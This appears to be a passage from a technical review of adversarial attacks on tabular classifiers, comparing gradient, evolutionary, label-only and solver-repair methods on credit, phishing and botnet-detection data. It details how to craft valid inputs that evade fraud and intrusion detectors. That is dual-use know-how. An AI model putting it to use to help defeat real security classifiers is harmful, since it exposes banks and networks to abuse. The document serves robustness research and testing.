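Simonetto and colleagues compared CAPGD with C-PGD and with LowProFool, an earlier gradient attack on tables. In proposing LowProFool, Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, imagined a loan applicant who lies on a form that an expert may check. The applicant should avoid changing the features that the expert considers important, such as income. LowProFool therefore minimises

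$$\ell(x+r,t)+\lambda\|v\odot r\|_2,$$

where $r$ is the perturbation, $t$ is the class that the attacker wants and $v$ contains a weight for each feature. The weights come from the correlation between each feature and the label. After every step, the attack clips each feature to its observed range, but it has no rules that relate features to one another.

In tests on four credit datasets, including Lending Club loans, LowProFool fooled the classifier almost 95% of the time on three and 86% of the time on the fourth. For these tests, Ballet and colleagues dropped unordered categories and treated whole numbers as continuous. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) compared three attacks that minimise the size of the perturbation instead of capping it, and found LowProFool's examples the least imperceptible, which casts doubt on the method's main claimed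 advantage.

The comparison used the same budget and the same five network designs as the 2024 test of C-PGD. TabTransformer and TabNet use attention to weigh features, and RLN learns how strongly to regularise each of its weights. STG learns which features to ignore, while VIME first learns to fill in hidden values. Each cell below gives the accuracy without an attack, then the robust accuracy against C-PGD and CAPGD, in percent:

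| Network | URL | LCLD | WiDS | CTU-13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 93.6 / 91.9 / 10.9 | 69.5 / 69.5 / 27.1 | 75.5 / 75.2 / 48.0 | 95.3 / 95.3 / 95.3 |
| RLN | 94.4 / 92.8 / 12.6 | 68.3 / 68.3 / 0.2 | 77.5 / 77.3 / 61.8 | 97.8 / 97.8 / 97.8 |
| VIME | 92.5 / 90.7 / 56.3 | 67.0 / 67.0 / 2.6 | 72.3 / 71.5 / 51.4 | 95.1 / 95.1 / 95.1 |
| STG | 93.3 / 93.3 / 72.6 | 66.4 / 66.4 / 55.5 | 77.6 / 77.5 / 65.1 | 95.3 / 95.3 / 95.3 |
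| TabNet | 93.4 / 88.5 / 19.3 | 67.4 / 67.4 / 6.3 | 79.7 / 76.0 / 10.2 | 96.1 / 96.1 / 96.1 |

CAPGD lowered robust accuracy for every network on three of the four datasets. On credit data, it reduced RLN's accuracy from 68.3% to 0.2%, whereas C-PGD had no effect. STG kept 55.5% accuracy on the same data under the same constraints, so CAPGD's success depends heavily on the network as well as on the constraints. LowProFool lowered accuracy in only one of the 20 combinations of network and dataset, from 69.5% to 69.2% for TabTransformer on credit data. LowProFool's earlier success rate of about 95% came from tests without constraints relating the features.

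Simonetto and colleagues also counted the inputs for which each attack found a valid adversarial example, pooling five runs and adding up all the datasets and networks. C-PGD succeeded on 132 inputs and LowProFool on three. CAPGD succeeded on all of these and on 6,597 others.

This is strong evidence that CAPGD is the better attack at ten iterations, but the comparison puts C-PGD at a disadvantage because its steps become negligible almost immediately. On images, Croce and Hein's adaptive steps lowered average robust accuracy to only 54.00%, from 54.84% with the best fixed step they tried. C-PGD's schedule therefore probably explains much of the gap of up to 81 points between C-PGD and CAPGD. A fairer test would also give C-PGD 1,000 iterations or a well-chosen fixed step.

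### What each component contributes

In an ablation study, researchers remove one component at a time to see how much it matters. These are some of the results for CAPGD, again as robust accuracy in percent, so a higher number means a weaker attack:

| Dataset and network | Full CAPGD | No repair | No start from the original | No random start | No adaptive step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL, TabTransformer | 10.9 | 10.9 | 11.8 | 12.6 | 34.6 |
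| LCLD, TabTransformer | 27.1 | 38.3 | 38.0 | 38.0 | 44.4 |
| LCLD, VIME | 2.6 | 17.9 | 7.1 | 7.3 | 3.6 |
| LCLD, TabNet | 6.3 | 30.4 | 33.1 | 10.8 | 7.3 |
| WiDS, TabNet | 10.2 | 10.1 | 20.7 | 17.5 | 42.3 |

The repair operator made a difference only on the credit data, where removing it raised TabNet's robust accuracy by 24 points. Its lack of effect on the URL data is consistent with its design, because it ignores inequalities and if-then rules, and the published examples of URL rules are of these kinds. The adaptive step mattered most on the URL and intensive-care data, and much less for VIME and TabNet on the credit data.

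Removing either starting point also weakened the attack. Part of that effect may come from making one attempt instead of two, since the study doesn't replace the missing start with another run. The study also doesn't test momentum separately, so the claim that every component contributes goes slightly beyond the evidence.

Simonetto and colleagues also checked whether the weaker variants break inputs that CAPGD misses, and found that they rarely do. For each variant, they pooled the inputs that either it or CAPGD could break. CAPGD broke about 99% or more of each pool, while the version without an adaptive step broke 83% and the version without a random start broke 87%. These figures combine five runs, which puts the version without a random start at a disadvantage because it gives the same result in every run.

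### Where CAPGD stops working

CAPGD found no valid adversarial examples for any network on the botnet data. To find out why, Simonetto and colleagues divided the 360 constraints into four groups:

- One equation with 90 features requires two ways of adding up the sent packets to agree.
- Another equation with 90 features does the same for received packets.
- 34 rules limit the average packet to 1,500 bytes.
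- 324 rules put statistics in order, for example by requiring a minimum not to exceed a maximum.

Removing any one group did not help CAPGD at all. They then enforced one group at a time, as well as random subsets of the ordering rules. The table gives the robust accuracy of three networks in percent:

| Constraints enforced | VIME | TabNet | RLN |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 360 | 95.1 | 96.1 | 97.8 |
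| Either 90-feature equation alone | 95.1 | 96.1 | 97.8 |
| All 324 ordering rules | 95.1 | 95.3 | 97.2 |
| 50% of the ordering rules | 93.2 | 84.5 | 94.9 |
| 25% of the ordering rules | 37.8 | 59.9 | 93.4 |
| 10% of the ordering rules | 11.3 | 43.0 | 85.2 |
| The 34 packet-size limits | 0.0 | 31.4 | 75.3 |

A single equation was enough to stop CAPGD. Both equations have sums on both sides, so the repair operator skips them, and a gradient step is very unlikely to satisfy an equation exactly. Rewriting each equation with a single feature on the left would allow a repair, but the repair would correct the whole discrepancy by changing that one feature, which might produce a negative number of packets.

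Each ordering rule is simple, but the attack has to satisfy all of them at once, and it does worse as their number grows. Many of them probably also leave little room for change. On a port with no traffic, for example, the minimum, maximum and total are all zero, so raising the minimum alone breaks a rule.

By contrast, only the packet-size limits among the 360 rules are non-linear as written, and CAPGD handles them best, so non-linearity is not the main obstacle here. Removing one group of rules didn't help because either equation alone, or the ordering rules alone, can block nearly every attack.

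Constraints cannot fully explain the high robust accuracy of the other two networks, STG and TabTransformer. Even with only the packet-size limits, STG stayed at 95.3% and TabTransformer fell only to 94.3%, so CAPGD may have trouble fooling these classifiers regardless of the constraints. For TabNet, adding evolutionary search brought robust accuracy down to zero, so CAPGD alone clearly missed adversarial examples that existed.

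## How MoEvA2 searches with three objectives

MoEvA2, which Simonetto and colleagues introduced alongside C-PGD in 2021, measures misclassification, distance and constraint violations as three separate numbers and uses no gradients. C-PGD and CAPGD instead combine the classifier's loss and the constraint penalties into a single number and follow its gradient. MoEvA2 is a genetic algorithm. It maintains a population of candidate inputs, creates new ones by mixing and randomly altering existing ones, and keeps the best for the next round, called a generation.

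The survey *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (2026) describes evolutionary methods as particularly useful when changes must satisfy structural or functional constraints. One reason, Cordy told TechTalks, is that a genetic algorithm can use constraint satisfaction directly to rank candidates, whereas a gradient attack needs a differentiable loss.

### Three objectives and Pareto dominance

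Let $h(x)$ be the probability that a two-class classifier assigns to the malicious class, and let $x_0$ be the original input. MoEvA2 minimises

$$g_1(x)=h(x),\qquad g_2(x)=\|x-x_0\|_p,\qquad g_3(x)=\sum_{\omega}p(x,\omega).$$

A candidate succeeds if $g_1(x)<t$, $g_2(x)\le\varepsilon$ and $g_3(x)=0$, where $t$ is the classifier's probability threshold for the label "malicious". The penalties in $g_3$ are those of C-PGD, but MoEvA2 can also include the non-convex ones because it doesn't need their gradients. With more than two classes, $g_1$ becomes the probability of the correct class or, if the attacker wants a particular wrong class, one minus the probability of that class.

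Usually no candidate is best on all three objectives, so the algorithm compares candidates by Pareto dominance. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Take four candidates, with a threshold $t$ of 0.5 and a budget $\varepsilon$ of 0.2:

| Candidate | Probability $g_1$ | Distance $g_2$ | Penalty $g_3$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
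| A | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 | Succeeds |
| B | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0 | Classifier still answers "malicious" |
| C | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.8 | Breaks a constraint |
| D | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.2 | Breaks a constraint |

A dominates D because it is better on all three objectives. A doesn't dominate B, which is closer to the original, or C, which has a lower probability. Nothing dominates A, B or C, so they form the first front. D is on the second front, which contains the candidates dominated only by members of the first.

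Dominance compares each objective only with itself, so nobody has to choose a weight for penalty relative to distance. Multiplying every penalty by 100 would leave the fronts unchanged, but in C-PGD it could reverse the direction of a step. The units of individual rules still matter, as they do in C-PGD, because $g_3$ adds the penalties without weights.

### One generation, step by step

The first population consists of copies of the original input. Simonetto and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that this worked better than random inputs. They attribute this to the original input already satisfying every constraint.

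MoEvA2 begins each generation by choosing parents. The paper's main text describes a binary tournament, which draws two candidates and keeps the one that dominates the other, but the appendix describes random selection. The difference may not matter much, because the algorithm also removes weak candidates at the end of each generation.

Two-point crossover then combines the parents by cutting both feature vectors at the same two places and swapping the parts between the cuts. Simonetto and colleagues choose it because children keep their parents' feature values, which helps to preserve constraint satisfaction. The children still satisfy rules about a single feature, but crossover can break a relationship between features. Suppose one parent is a 36-month loan of 10,000 with an instalment of 332.14, and the other is a loan of 10,500 with an instalment of 348.75 at the same rate and term. If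 the swapped part includes the amount but not the instalment, both children violate the annuity formula that their parents satisfied.

Next, polynomial mutation randomly alters some of the children's mutable features. In its basic form, it changes a feature with bounds $l$ and $u$ as follows:

$$x'=x+\Delta\,(u-l),\qquad \Delta=\begin{cases}(2r)^{1/(\eta+1)}-1 & \text{if } r<0.5,\\ 1-(2(1-r))^{1/(\eta+1)} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

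where $r$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and a larger $\eta$ makes large changes rarer. If loan amounts span 40,000 and $\eta$ is 20, half of all mutations change the amount by less than about 1,300, while one in five changes it by more than about 2,950. MoEvA2's mutation keeps every feature within its bounds and leaves immutable features alone, but it doesn't enforce relationships.

Finally, the algorithm adds the children to the population and selects which candidates survive. It accepts whole fronts, starting with the first, until the next front does not fit. It fills the remaining places from that front, favouring candidates near reference directions that have few survivors so far. These directions represent different trade-offs between the objectives, so favouring the sparse ones keeps the population diverse. The selection rules come from R-NSGA-III, an existing algorithm for problems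 with several objectives. Simonetto and colleagues note that other search algorithms could use the same three objectives.

This survival step doesn't use the thresholds $t$ and $\varepsilon$. An unaltered copy of the original can never be dominated, however confidently the classifier recognises it, because no altered input can be closer to the original. In a crowded first front, selection by reference directions could even keep B and C over A, the only successful candidate. MoEvA2 returns the last population, so an implementation should also save any successful candidates from earlier generations.

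### Why invalid candidates can be useful

C breaks a constraint, but it has the lowest probability of the four. If a later mutation repaired the violation without changing much else, the result might be (0.35, 0.12, 0), which fools the classifier by a wider margin than A. Crossover with a valid candidate might do the same by replacing the feature that causes the violation.

Some valid inputs are also easier to reach through invalid ones. In the botnet data, two sums of the sent packets must be equal. If a mutation adds three packets to one sum, the candidate is invalid until another mutation adds three to the other. A search that discarded every invalid candidate would need to make both changes at once.

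Random mutations rarely satisfy an equation between continuous features exactly, but MoEvA2 can more easily leave all the features in the equation unchanged. Suppose each of the 432 mutable features in the botnet data mutates with probability 1/432, so one feature changes per child on average. A child would then leave any given set of 90 features unchanged about 81% of the time. A gradient step normally moves all the mutable features at once, which helps explain why a single 90-feature equation was enough to stop CAPGD.

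### Results on neural networks and random forests

Simonetto and colleagues attacked neural networks on two datasets and random forests on four. A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees, each of which compares individual features with fixed cut-off values. C-PGD can't attack a forest directly because forests have no useful gradients. These are the results for MoEvA2:

| Model and dataset | Constraint satisfaction rate | Misclassification rate | Valid success rate |
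|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, LCLD | 100% | 99.90% | 97.48% |
| Neural network, CTU-13 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Random forest, LCLD | 99.98% | 61.84% | 41.51% |
| Random forest, CTU-13 | 100% | 7.62% | 5.41% |
| Random forest, malware | 100% | 100% | 39.30% |
| Random forest, URL | 100% | 32.06% | 31.89% |

The constraint satisfaction rates are much less informative than the other two columns, because one almost unaltered copy of the original in the final population is enough to satisfy the constraints. On the URL data, nearly every input with a candidate that the forest misclassified also had one that was both misclassified and valid, so the constraints hardly hindered the attack. On the malware data, MoEvA2 found a misclassified candidate for every file, but for 60.7% of the files no candidate was both misclassified and valid.

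On LCLD, the network and the forest both had an AUC of 0.72, yet the valid success rate was 97.48% against the network and 41.51% against the forest. On CTU-13, both had an AUC above 0.99, and the gap in success rate was wider. This may be because a small mutation affects a tree only if it moves a feature past a cut-off value. The forest's probability therefore stays constant over whole regions, where $g_1$ cannot guide the search.

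The forests may also have fewer valid adversarial examples to find. A failed search doesn't show which explanation is correct, so 5.41% is a lower limit on the share of botnet inputs that have a valid adversarial example.

For comparison, Simonetto and colleagues ran an attack designed for decision trees, which modifies features until the predictions of enough trees change. This attack does not account for the constraints. It found no valid adversarial examples on three datasets and had a success rate of 8.50% on the URL data.

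### How many generations the attack needs

The number of generations that the attack needs varies greatly between datasets. For the two neural networks, the valid success rates were:

| Dataset | Generations | Valid success rate |
|---|---|---|
| LCLD | 50 | 95.45% |
| LCLD | 100 | 97.48% |
| LCLD | 200 | 98.45% |
| CTU-13 | 100 | 12.92% |
| CTU-13 | 500 | 99.48% |
| CTU-13 | 1,000 | 100% |

On LCLD, the attack reached 84% after 12 generations. When Simonetto and colleagues tried 100 generations on CTU-13, the probability of the malicious class was falling slowly but didn't reach the threshold. The botnet data has far more mutable features than the credit data, so random mutations take longer to find useful combinations.

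A longer run succeeded every time against the botnet neural network, but a tester who stopped at 100 generations could have concluded that the network resisted 87% of attacks. The low success rate against the CTU-13 forest has a different cause, since that attack already had 1,000 generations. A tester should therefore raise the number of generations until the success rate levels off, and treat even that rate as a lower limit.

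The main experiments used 100 generations and an L2 budget of 0.2 for LCLD, and 1,000 generations and a budget of 4 for CTU-13. With every feature rescaled to between 0 and 1, the largest possible L2 distances are 6.86 for LCLD and 27.48 for CTU-13. On LCLD, raising the budget above 0.2 did not significantly improve the results.

Better crossover might reduce the number of generations. *MoCo-EA* (2026), an evolutionary attack on image classifiers, searches along curves between adversarial examples instead of mixing their values at random. It needed a handful of generations, while a standard evolutionary attack typically needed hundreds. On loan data, this approach could produce invalid examples, because a point between two valid loans can violate the instalment formula.

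### An earlier attack with weighted objectives

MoEvA2 developed from an attack on a real bank's software. In *Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2020) worked with BGL BNP Paribas in Luxembourg on a random forest that approves or rejects overdraft requests. Each request has 46 features, and the attacker can change 16 of them. Three existing attacks fooled the forest or a surrogate for it in 17% to 80% of cases, but none of the resulting requests satisfied the bank's constraints.

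Their own attack, CoEvA2, is a genetic algorithm that minimises a single weighted sum:

$$\text{fitness}(x)=2f_1(x)+f_2(x)+100f_3(x)+1000f_4(x).$$

Here $f_1$ is the probability of rejection, $f_2$ is the distance from the original request, $f_3$ is one divided by the overdraft amount, and $f_4$ is the average constraint penalty. The $f_3$ term directs the search towards large overdrafts, which would cost the bank most. Ghamizi and colleagues chose the weights to match the bank's priorities.

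The weights affect which candidates survive. Without the overdraft term, the four candidates in the earlier example would score 0.90 for A, 1.29 for B, 201.05 for D and 800.82 for C. C would lose a tournament against any of the others, although it is on the first Pareto front. CoEvA2 also allows invalid candidates, to give the search a smoother path, but the heavy penalty eliminates many of them quickly.

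CoEvA2 ran for 10,000 generations with 40 candidates on each of 4,000 rejected requests. A successful example had to satisfy the constraints, obtain approval and ask for more than 1,000 currency units. The researchers also removed parts of the fitness function to see what each contributed:

| Terms in the fitness function | Satisfies constraints | Misclassified | Both | Both, and above 1,000 units |
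|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 58.9% | 27.1% | 17.2% | 8.45% |
| Without distance | 0% | 31.18% | 0% | 0% |
| Without overdraft amount | 100% | 18.79% | 18.79% | 0% |
| Constraint penalty only | 0% | 57.15% | 0% | 0% |

A search that minimised only the constraint penalty never satisfied the constraints. CoEvA2 starts from requests with random values in their mutable features, and Ghamizi and colleagues suggest that, without a distance term, the search moves too far from the valid original. MoEvA2 initially avoids this problem by starting from copies of the original.

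The experiment also shows that an objective's weight is a poor measure of its influence. Distance had the smallest weight, yet removing it reduced constraint satisfaction from 58.9% to zero. In the search that used only the penalty, distances ranged from 0.2 to more than 1,000, so even with a weight of 1, the distance term could have been as large as the penalty term.

The evidence that Pareto sorting explains MoEvA2's higher success rates is weak, and no experiment isolates its effect. Ghamizi and colleagues tried NSGA-2, an older algorithm based on Pareto fronts, and found only limited improvement over their weighted sum. Besides its sorting method, MoEvA2 differs in its starting population and omits the overdraft objective, and Simonetto and colleagues tested it on other data and models.

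A single objective can also work well in other settings. *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (2026) uses a genetic algorithm with one penalty-based objective to find a perturbation that works across many images, and reports better results than existing methods. The clearer advantage of MoEvA2's design is that no one has to choose new weights for every domain.

### Evolutionary and swarm attacks on intrusion detectors

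Around the same time, Alhajjar, Maxwell and Bastian (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, applied a genetic algorithm and particle swarm optimisation to network traffic. Particle swarm optimisation also uses a population of candidates, but instead of producing children from parents, it moves each candidate through the feature space, partly towards the best point that candidate has visited and partly towards the best point the whole swarm has found.

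Alhajjar and colleagues tested both methods on NSL-KDD and UNSW-NB15, along with a neural network that generates adversarial examples and a baseline that makes random changes. They report high misclassification rates against eleven kinds of model and against a combination of several classifiers that vote. High rates across so many kinds of model suggest that the weakness isn't limited to neural networks.

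They recognise that network features can depend on one another and that an attacker can't control all of them. But they report misclassification rates, which aren't comparable with MoEvA2's valid success rate on CTU-13. A particle swarm may also fail to keep dependent features consistent. In the standard version, each feature moves by its own random fraction, so the swarm can break an equation between features as easily as a gradient step can.

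Evolutionary search can also change real objects instead of feature vectors. Alhajjar and colleagues describe how Xu, Qi and Evans randomly altered malicious samples to find variants that a classifier accepts but that still do harm. Simonetto and colleagues point out that such attacks, which others have also carried out on PDF and Windows files, must run every candidate through a checker. MoEvA2 avoids this by evaluating formulas on the feature vector, but its results are reliable only if the formulas are accurate.

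### What the attacker must know

MoEvA2 needs the probability that the classifier gives each candidate, the list of features, the features that the attacker can change, and the constraints. Simonetto and colleagues call it a grey-box attack because it needs this information but not the classifier's parameters or architecture. It works on any classifier that returns probabilities.

The attacker also needs to query the classifier many times. CoEvA2 replaces half of its 40 candidates in each generation, so 10,000 generations require about 200,000 new evaluations for a single overdraft request. A bank would probably notice so many requests from one customer. The attack is more realistic for an insider, an attacker with a good surrogate model, or a bank testing its own system. It would be slow even for the bank, since the 4,000 runs took about 24 days, or nearly nine minutes per request.

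Many deployed systems return only a decision, such as "approved" or "rejected". In that case, $g_1$ would be 1 for every rejected candidate and 0 for every approved one, so MoEvA2 couldn't use it to rank rejected candidates by how close they were to approval.

### Attacks that see only the label

Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary on the Table*, search for the boundary between two classes using labels alone. Their attack has three stages:

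1. Expansion makes random changes of increasing size until the label changes.
2. Bisection takes the last point with the old label and the first with the new one, then repeatedly tests a point between them to narrow the gap.
3. Refinement moves features back towards their original values, one at a time, and keeps each move only if the label remains wrong.

The attack concentrates on important features, which it identifies with SHAP values. These estimate how much each feature contributes to a prediction, usually by comparing the model's output for many altered inputs. Obtaining SHAP values from labels alone could take many extra queries, and Kazoom and colleagues don't explain how they do it. They report average iteration counts between 3 and 10, but these don't show how many queries the whole attack needs.

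On five datasets, the attack's success rate was between 95% and 100% against every model, including boosted trees and TabPFN, a neural network pretrained to classify small tables. The attack keeps values within their ranges, preserves whole numbers and chooses valid categories. The paper mentions business rules but reports no test of relationships between features.

One of the datasets, for example, contains finished games of tic-tac-toe in which X moves first, so a board always has either equal numbers of X's and O's or one extra X. If an attack changes one X to an O on a full board with five X's and four O's, every square still holds a valid symbol, but no game could end with that board. The 100% success rate on this dataset therefore doesn't show how many of the altered boards are possible.

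Another dataset, which describes weights on a balance, raises doubts about what counts as a mistake. The correct label depends on each weight multiplied by its distance from the centre. A weight of 3 at distance 2 on the left tips the balance left against a weight of 5 at distance 1 on the right. If the attack moves the right-hand weight to distance 2, the balance tips right. A classifier that answers "right" is now correct, but the changed label still counts as a successful attack.

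Label-only attacks could use domain constraints too, because checking a formula doesn't require access to the model. They could reject any invalid point during expansion, but bisection would be harder. As with projection in CAPGD, a point between two valid records may break a non-linear rule, so the attacks would need to repair each point before testing it.

More recent testing software still checks few rules. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, present AURORA, which includes five attacks, four of which need only queries. The constrained versions round whole-number features and select a single category. AURORA counts a successful example fully if its distance from the original is within a threshold calculated from the dataset, and as a tenth at twice that threshold. Its validity checks cover only the encoding of categories,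 so a loan with an instalment 16.61 too low would pass.

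## Correcting examples after the attack

The attacks described so far account for domain constraints during the search. A simpler approach is to run any existing attack first, then correct the result until it satisfies the constraints. The correction can use a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a list of formulas. Solvers handle equations and if-then rules, which gradient steps handle badly.

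The weakness of this plan is that the correction changes the example again, and the classifier may then label it correctly. Suppose a bank's records contain mortgage debt, credit card debt and total debt, and its classifier refuses any applicant whose total exceeds 155,000. An applicant has a mortgage of 150,000 and card debt of 10,000. An attack lowers only the total, from 160,000 to 154,000. Changing any one of the three features can restore the sum:

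| Feature that the correction changes | Mortgage | Card debt | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 150,000 | 10,000 | 160,000 | Refused |
| Mortgage | 144,000 | 10,000 | 154,000 | Approved |
| Card debt | 150,000 | 4,000 | 154,000 | Approved |

All three records are valid, but the first is just the original application. The outcome depends on which features the correction may change, and the constraint doesn't determine that choice.

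Sometimes no nearby correction produces a valid record that the classifier still misclassifies. The classifier is trained on real records, so its predictions for impossible ones are largely arbitrary. An unconstrained attack can exploit those predictions, and the error may disappear once the record is corrected to satisfy the constraints.

### Two early failures

One baseline in the FENCE paper corrected examples after the attack. Chernikova and Oprea ran the Carlini-Wagner attack, then kept the value of each feature family's representative feature and recomputed the rest of the family. The corrected examples fooled the malicious-domain classifier for only 2 of 412 domains, or about 0.5%. The paper prints this rate as 0.005%, apparently by adding a percent sign to the fraction 0.005.

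The Carlini-Wagner attack changes almost every feature, whereas FENCE changes four on average, so the correction had many changes to overwrite. The baseline failed even though FENCE's Projected attack found adversarial examples that satisfy FENCE's rules for nearly all of the same domains.

Simonetto and colleagues had no more success in 2021 when they combined PGD with Gurobi, a solver for mathematical optimisation. They used it to search for a point that satisfied the constraints, lay close to PGD's example and stayed within the perturbation budget. The valid success rate was zero on both neural networks, however many iterations PGD ran.

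On the botnet data, the solver found a valid point for every input, but the classifier still classified all of them as malicious. On the credit data, the solver found a valid point for only 2.43% of inputs, and none of those evaded the classifier.

Simonetto and colleagues attribute the second kind of failure to the limited budget. But the original loan satisfies every constraint and lies at distance zero, so a valid point within the budget always exists. The solver may have failed because of the non-linear rules, the precision needed to satisfy equations or the requirement to stay close to PGD's example. MoEvA2 succeeded on nearly all the loans within the same budget, so the solver's failure is weak evidence that the credit network is robust.

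### Releasing a few features

Also in 2021, Sheatsley and colleagues limited how many features the correction could change. They used the clauses that they had learned with Valiant's algorithm and a modified version of DPLL, a classic method for solving logical formulas. The correction has three steps:

1. For each feature, count the clauses that its current value satisfies.
2. Release the features that satisfy the fewest clauses, up to 20% of all features, and fix the rest.
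3. Try values for the released features until every clause holds, backtracking whenever a choice leads to a dead end.

A clause holds if at least one feature satisfies it, so the more clauses a feature satisfies, the more of them may break when it changes. Sheatsley and colleagues call the released features the "most constrained". Ben-Tov and colleagues reuse the ranking in CaFA and release the same features, but call them the least constrained.

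When DPLL chooses a new range for a continuous feature, the feature takes the edge of that range nearest to its old value, which keeps the change small.

The 20% limit is a compromise, because releasing fewer features preserves more of the attack but makes it less likely that any combination of values satisfies the clauses. The datasets had 10 and 11 features, so the limit allowed only two features to change. On the phishing data, about 40% of PGD's examples could not be corrected within this limit. Sheatsley and colleagues counted these as correctly classified, so part of the accuracy they attribute to domain constraints comes from the limit on the correction.

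They suspected that PGD was a poor first stage because it changes every feature a little, while the correction can repair only two. Their alternative, the Constrained Saliency Projection (CSP), changes one feature per iteration:

$$i=\arg\max_j |S_j|,\qquad x_i\leftarrow x_i+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(S_i).$$

The saliency $S_j$ measures how strongly changing feature $j$ moves the classifier towards the target class and away from the others. It is zero if the change would push the scores for the target class and the other classes in the same direction. After ten iterations, at most 10% of CSP's examples broke a clause, compared with nearly 60% of PGD's, and DPLL could correct almost all of them.

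Sheatsley and colleagues also tried enforcing the clauses throughout the attack. In some cases, this trapped the search in small valid regions around the original input. Correcting only at the end lets the attack cross the invalid space between these regions, much as MoEvA2 does by keeping invalid candidates.

### How CaFA prepares an example

Ben-Tov and colleagues kept the two stages in CaFA but designed a new attack for the first one. Their attack, TabPGD, handles numbers, whole numbers and categories differently. It starts from a random point within the budget, and each iteration begins with a step scaled to each feature:

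$$x_{\text{temp}}=x'+\alpha\,R\odot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x'}\,\ell\big),$$

where $x'$ is the current example and $R$ contains the range of every feature. The budget $\varepsilon$ is 1/30 of each range, and $\alpha$ is a hundredth of that. If loan amounts span 40,000 and instalments span 1,500, the amount moves by 13.33 per iteration and the instalment by 0.50. Over the whole attack, they can move at most 1,333 and 50 from their original values.

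TabPGD then rounds whole-number features. The published pseudocode passes only the rounded value to the next iteration. With these settings, rounding to the nearest integer would cancel every step for a feature with a range below 1,500, so an implementation should also keep the unrounded value. Whole-number features with a range below 30 can't change, because a change of 1 would exceed the budget.

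For categories, TabPGD adds up the gradients from all iterations and chooses the category with the largest total. Suppose a feature has categories A, B and C:

| Iteration | Gradient (A, B, C) | Running total (A, B, C) | Category chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 | B |
| 2 | 0.1, −0.2, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.1, 0.4 | C |
| 3 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | C |

An attack that used only the latest gradient would switch back to B in the third iteration. The running total makes the choice more stable, and the encoding is always valid because exactly one category applies.

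The budget limits changes only to features whose values have an order, so TabPGD can replace any category with any other. This gives the attack a lot of freedom, since 5 of the 10 features in the phishing data are categorical, as are 4 of 11 in the bank data and 7 of 13 in Adult, a dataset for predicting people's incomes.

TabNet represents categories as points in a continuous space instead of columns of zeros and ones. To attack TabNet, TabPGD moves an example's point along the gradient and then selects the category whose point is nearest.

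### Freezing unimportant features

TabPGD stops as soon as the classifier makes a mistake, but by then it may have changed features that did not contribute to that mistake. An extension called CWL0, adapted from an attack by Carlini and Wagner, removes such changes. After each run of TabPGD, it gives every feature a score

$$p_i=\frac{g_i\,\delta_i}{R_i},$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient at the altered example and $\delta_i$ is the change to the feature. The product $g_i\delta_i$ estimates how much the change raised the loss. CWL0 freezes the feature with the lowest score at its original value and runs TabPGD again. It repeats this up to 30 times or until it makes no further progress. For a category, it adds up the scores of all the columns in the encoding.

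Dividing by $R_i$ makes the score depend on the feature's units. The product $g_i\delta_i$ is the same whether an amount is in dollars or cents, but the range in cents is 100 times as large, so the score is one hundredth as large. The features therefore need a common scale before the attack compares their scores.

CWL0 also makes examples more likely to be valid, although it uses no rules relating features to one another. On the phishing data, it cut the average number of changed features in valid adversarial examples from 5.5 to 2.1 and raised the valid success rate before correction from 19% to 47%. The original record usually satisfies the rules, so an attack that changes fewer features has fewer chances to break them.

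### How CaFA uses the solver

CaFA's second stage combines the denial constraints it mined from past records into one logical formula. The formula also includes the permitted values of each feature and a limit on how much the correction may change that feature. If the example already satisfies the constraints, CaFA leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, it ranks the features as Sheatsley and colleagues do, lets the lowest-ranked ones vary and uses Z3, a solver that handles numerical comparisons as well as logic, to find values for them.

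CaFA releases at most half of the features and uses binary search to find the smallest number that works. On the phishing data, it might release three of the ten features first. If Z3 finds a solution, CaFA tries fewer; otherwise, it tries more. Binary search is suitable because any solution with three released features is still a solution when a fourth is released.

The formula doesn't include the classifier, so Z3 returns values that satisfy the rules whether or not the result still fools the model. CaFA relies on changing few features to keep the example misclassified. Ben-Tov and colleagues suggest making misclassification an explicit goal of the correction, or requiring the correction to satisfy most of the rules instead of all of them. An attacker could also use the solver to find several solutions and test each one on the classifier.

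### What the correction gains and loses

Ben-Tov and colleagues tested CaFA on multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are standard neural networks, and on TabNet. The MLP results are averages over three runs with 1,000 test records each. The table shows the percentages before and after the solver:

| Dataset and first stage | Satisfies the rules | Misclassified | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, TabPGD | 19.4 → 88.5 | 99.8 → 78.5 | 19.3 → 67.0 |
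| Phishing, TabPGD with CWL0 | 49.6 → 93.3 | 94.0 → 63.5 | 47.4 → 58.5 |
| Bank, TabPGD | 10.2 → 56.7 | 77.1 → 54.5 | 9.9 → 28.4 |
| Bank, TabPGD with CWL0 | 16.2 → 66.4 | 78.1 → 44.7 | 16.0 → 27.3 |
| Adult, TabPGD | 16.7 → 54.0 | 86.6 → 72.6 | 16.3 → 32.5 |
| Adult, TabPGD with CWL0 | 20.8 → 61.7 | 87.5 → 65.2 | 20.4 → 32.4 |

The solver raised the valid success rate in every case, but it undid many misclassifications, lowering the misclassification rate by 14 to 33 percentage points. It also left many examples invalid. Any solution the solver finds satisfies the rules, but a solution may not exist when half of the features are fixed.

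These figures also give a rough estimate of how often corrected examples are still misclassified. On the bank data, applying the solver after TabPGD raised the share of valid examples by 46.6 points and the share of examples both valid and misclassified by 18.5 points, so about 40% of the repaired examples were still misclassified. The estimates are 69% for phishing and 43% for Adult.

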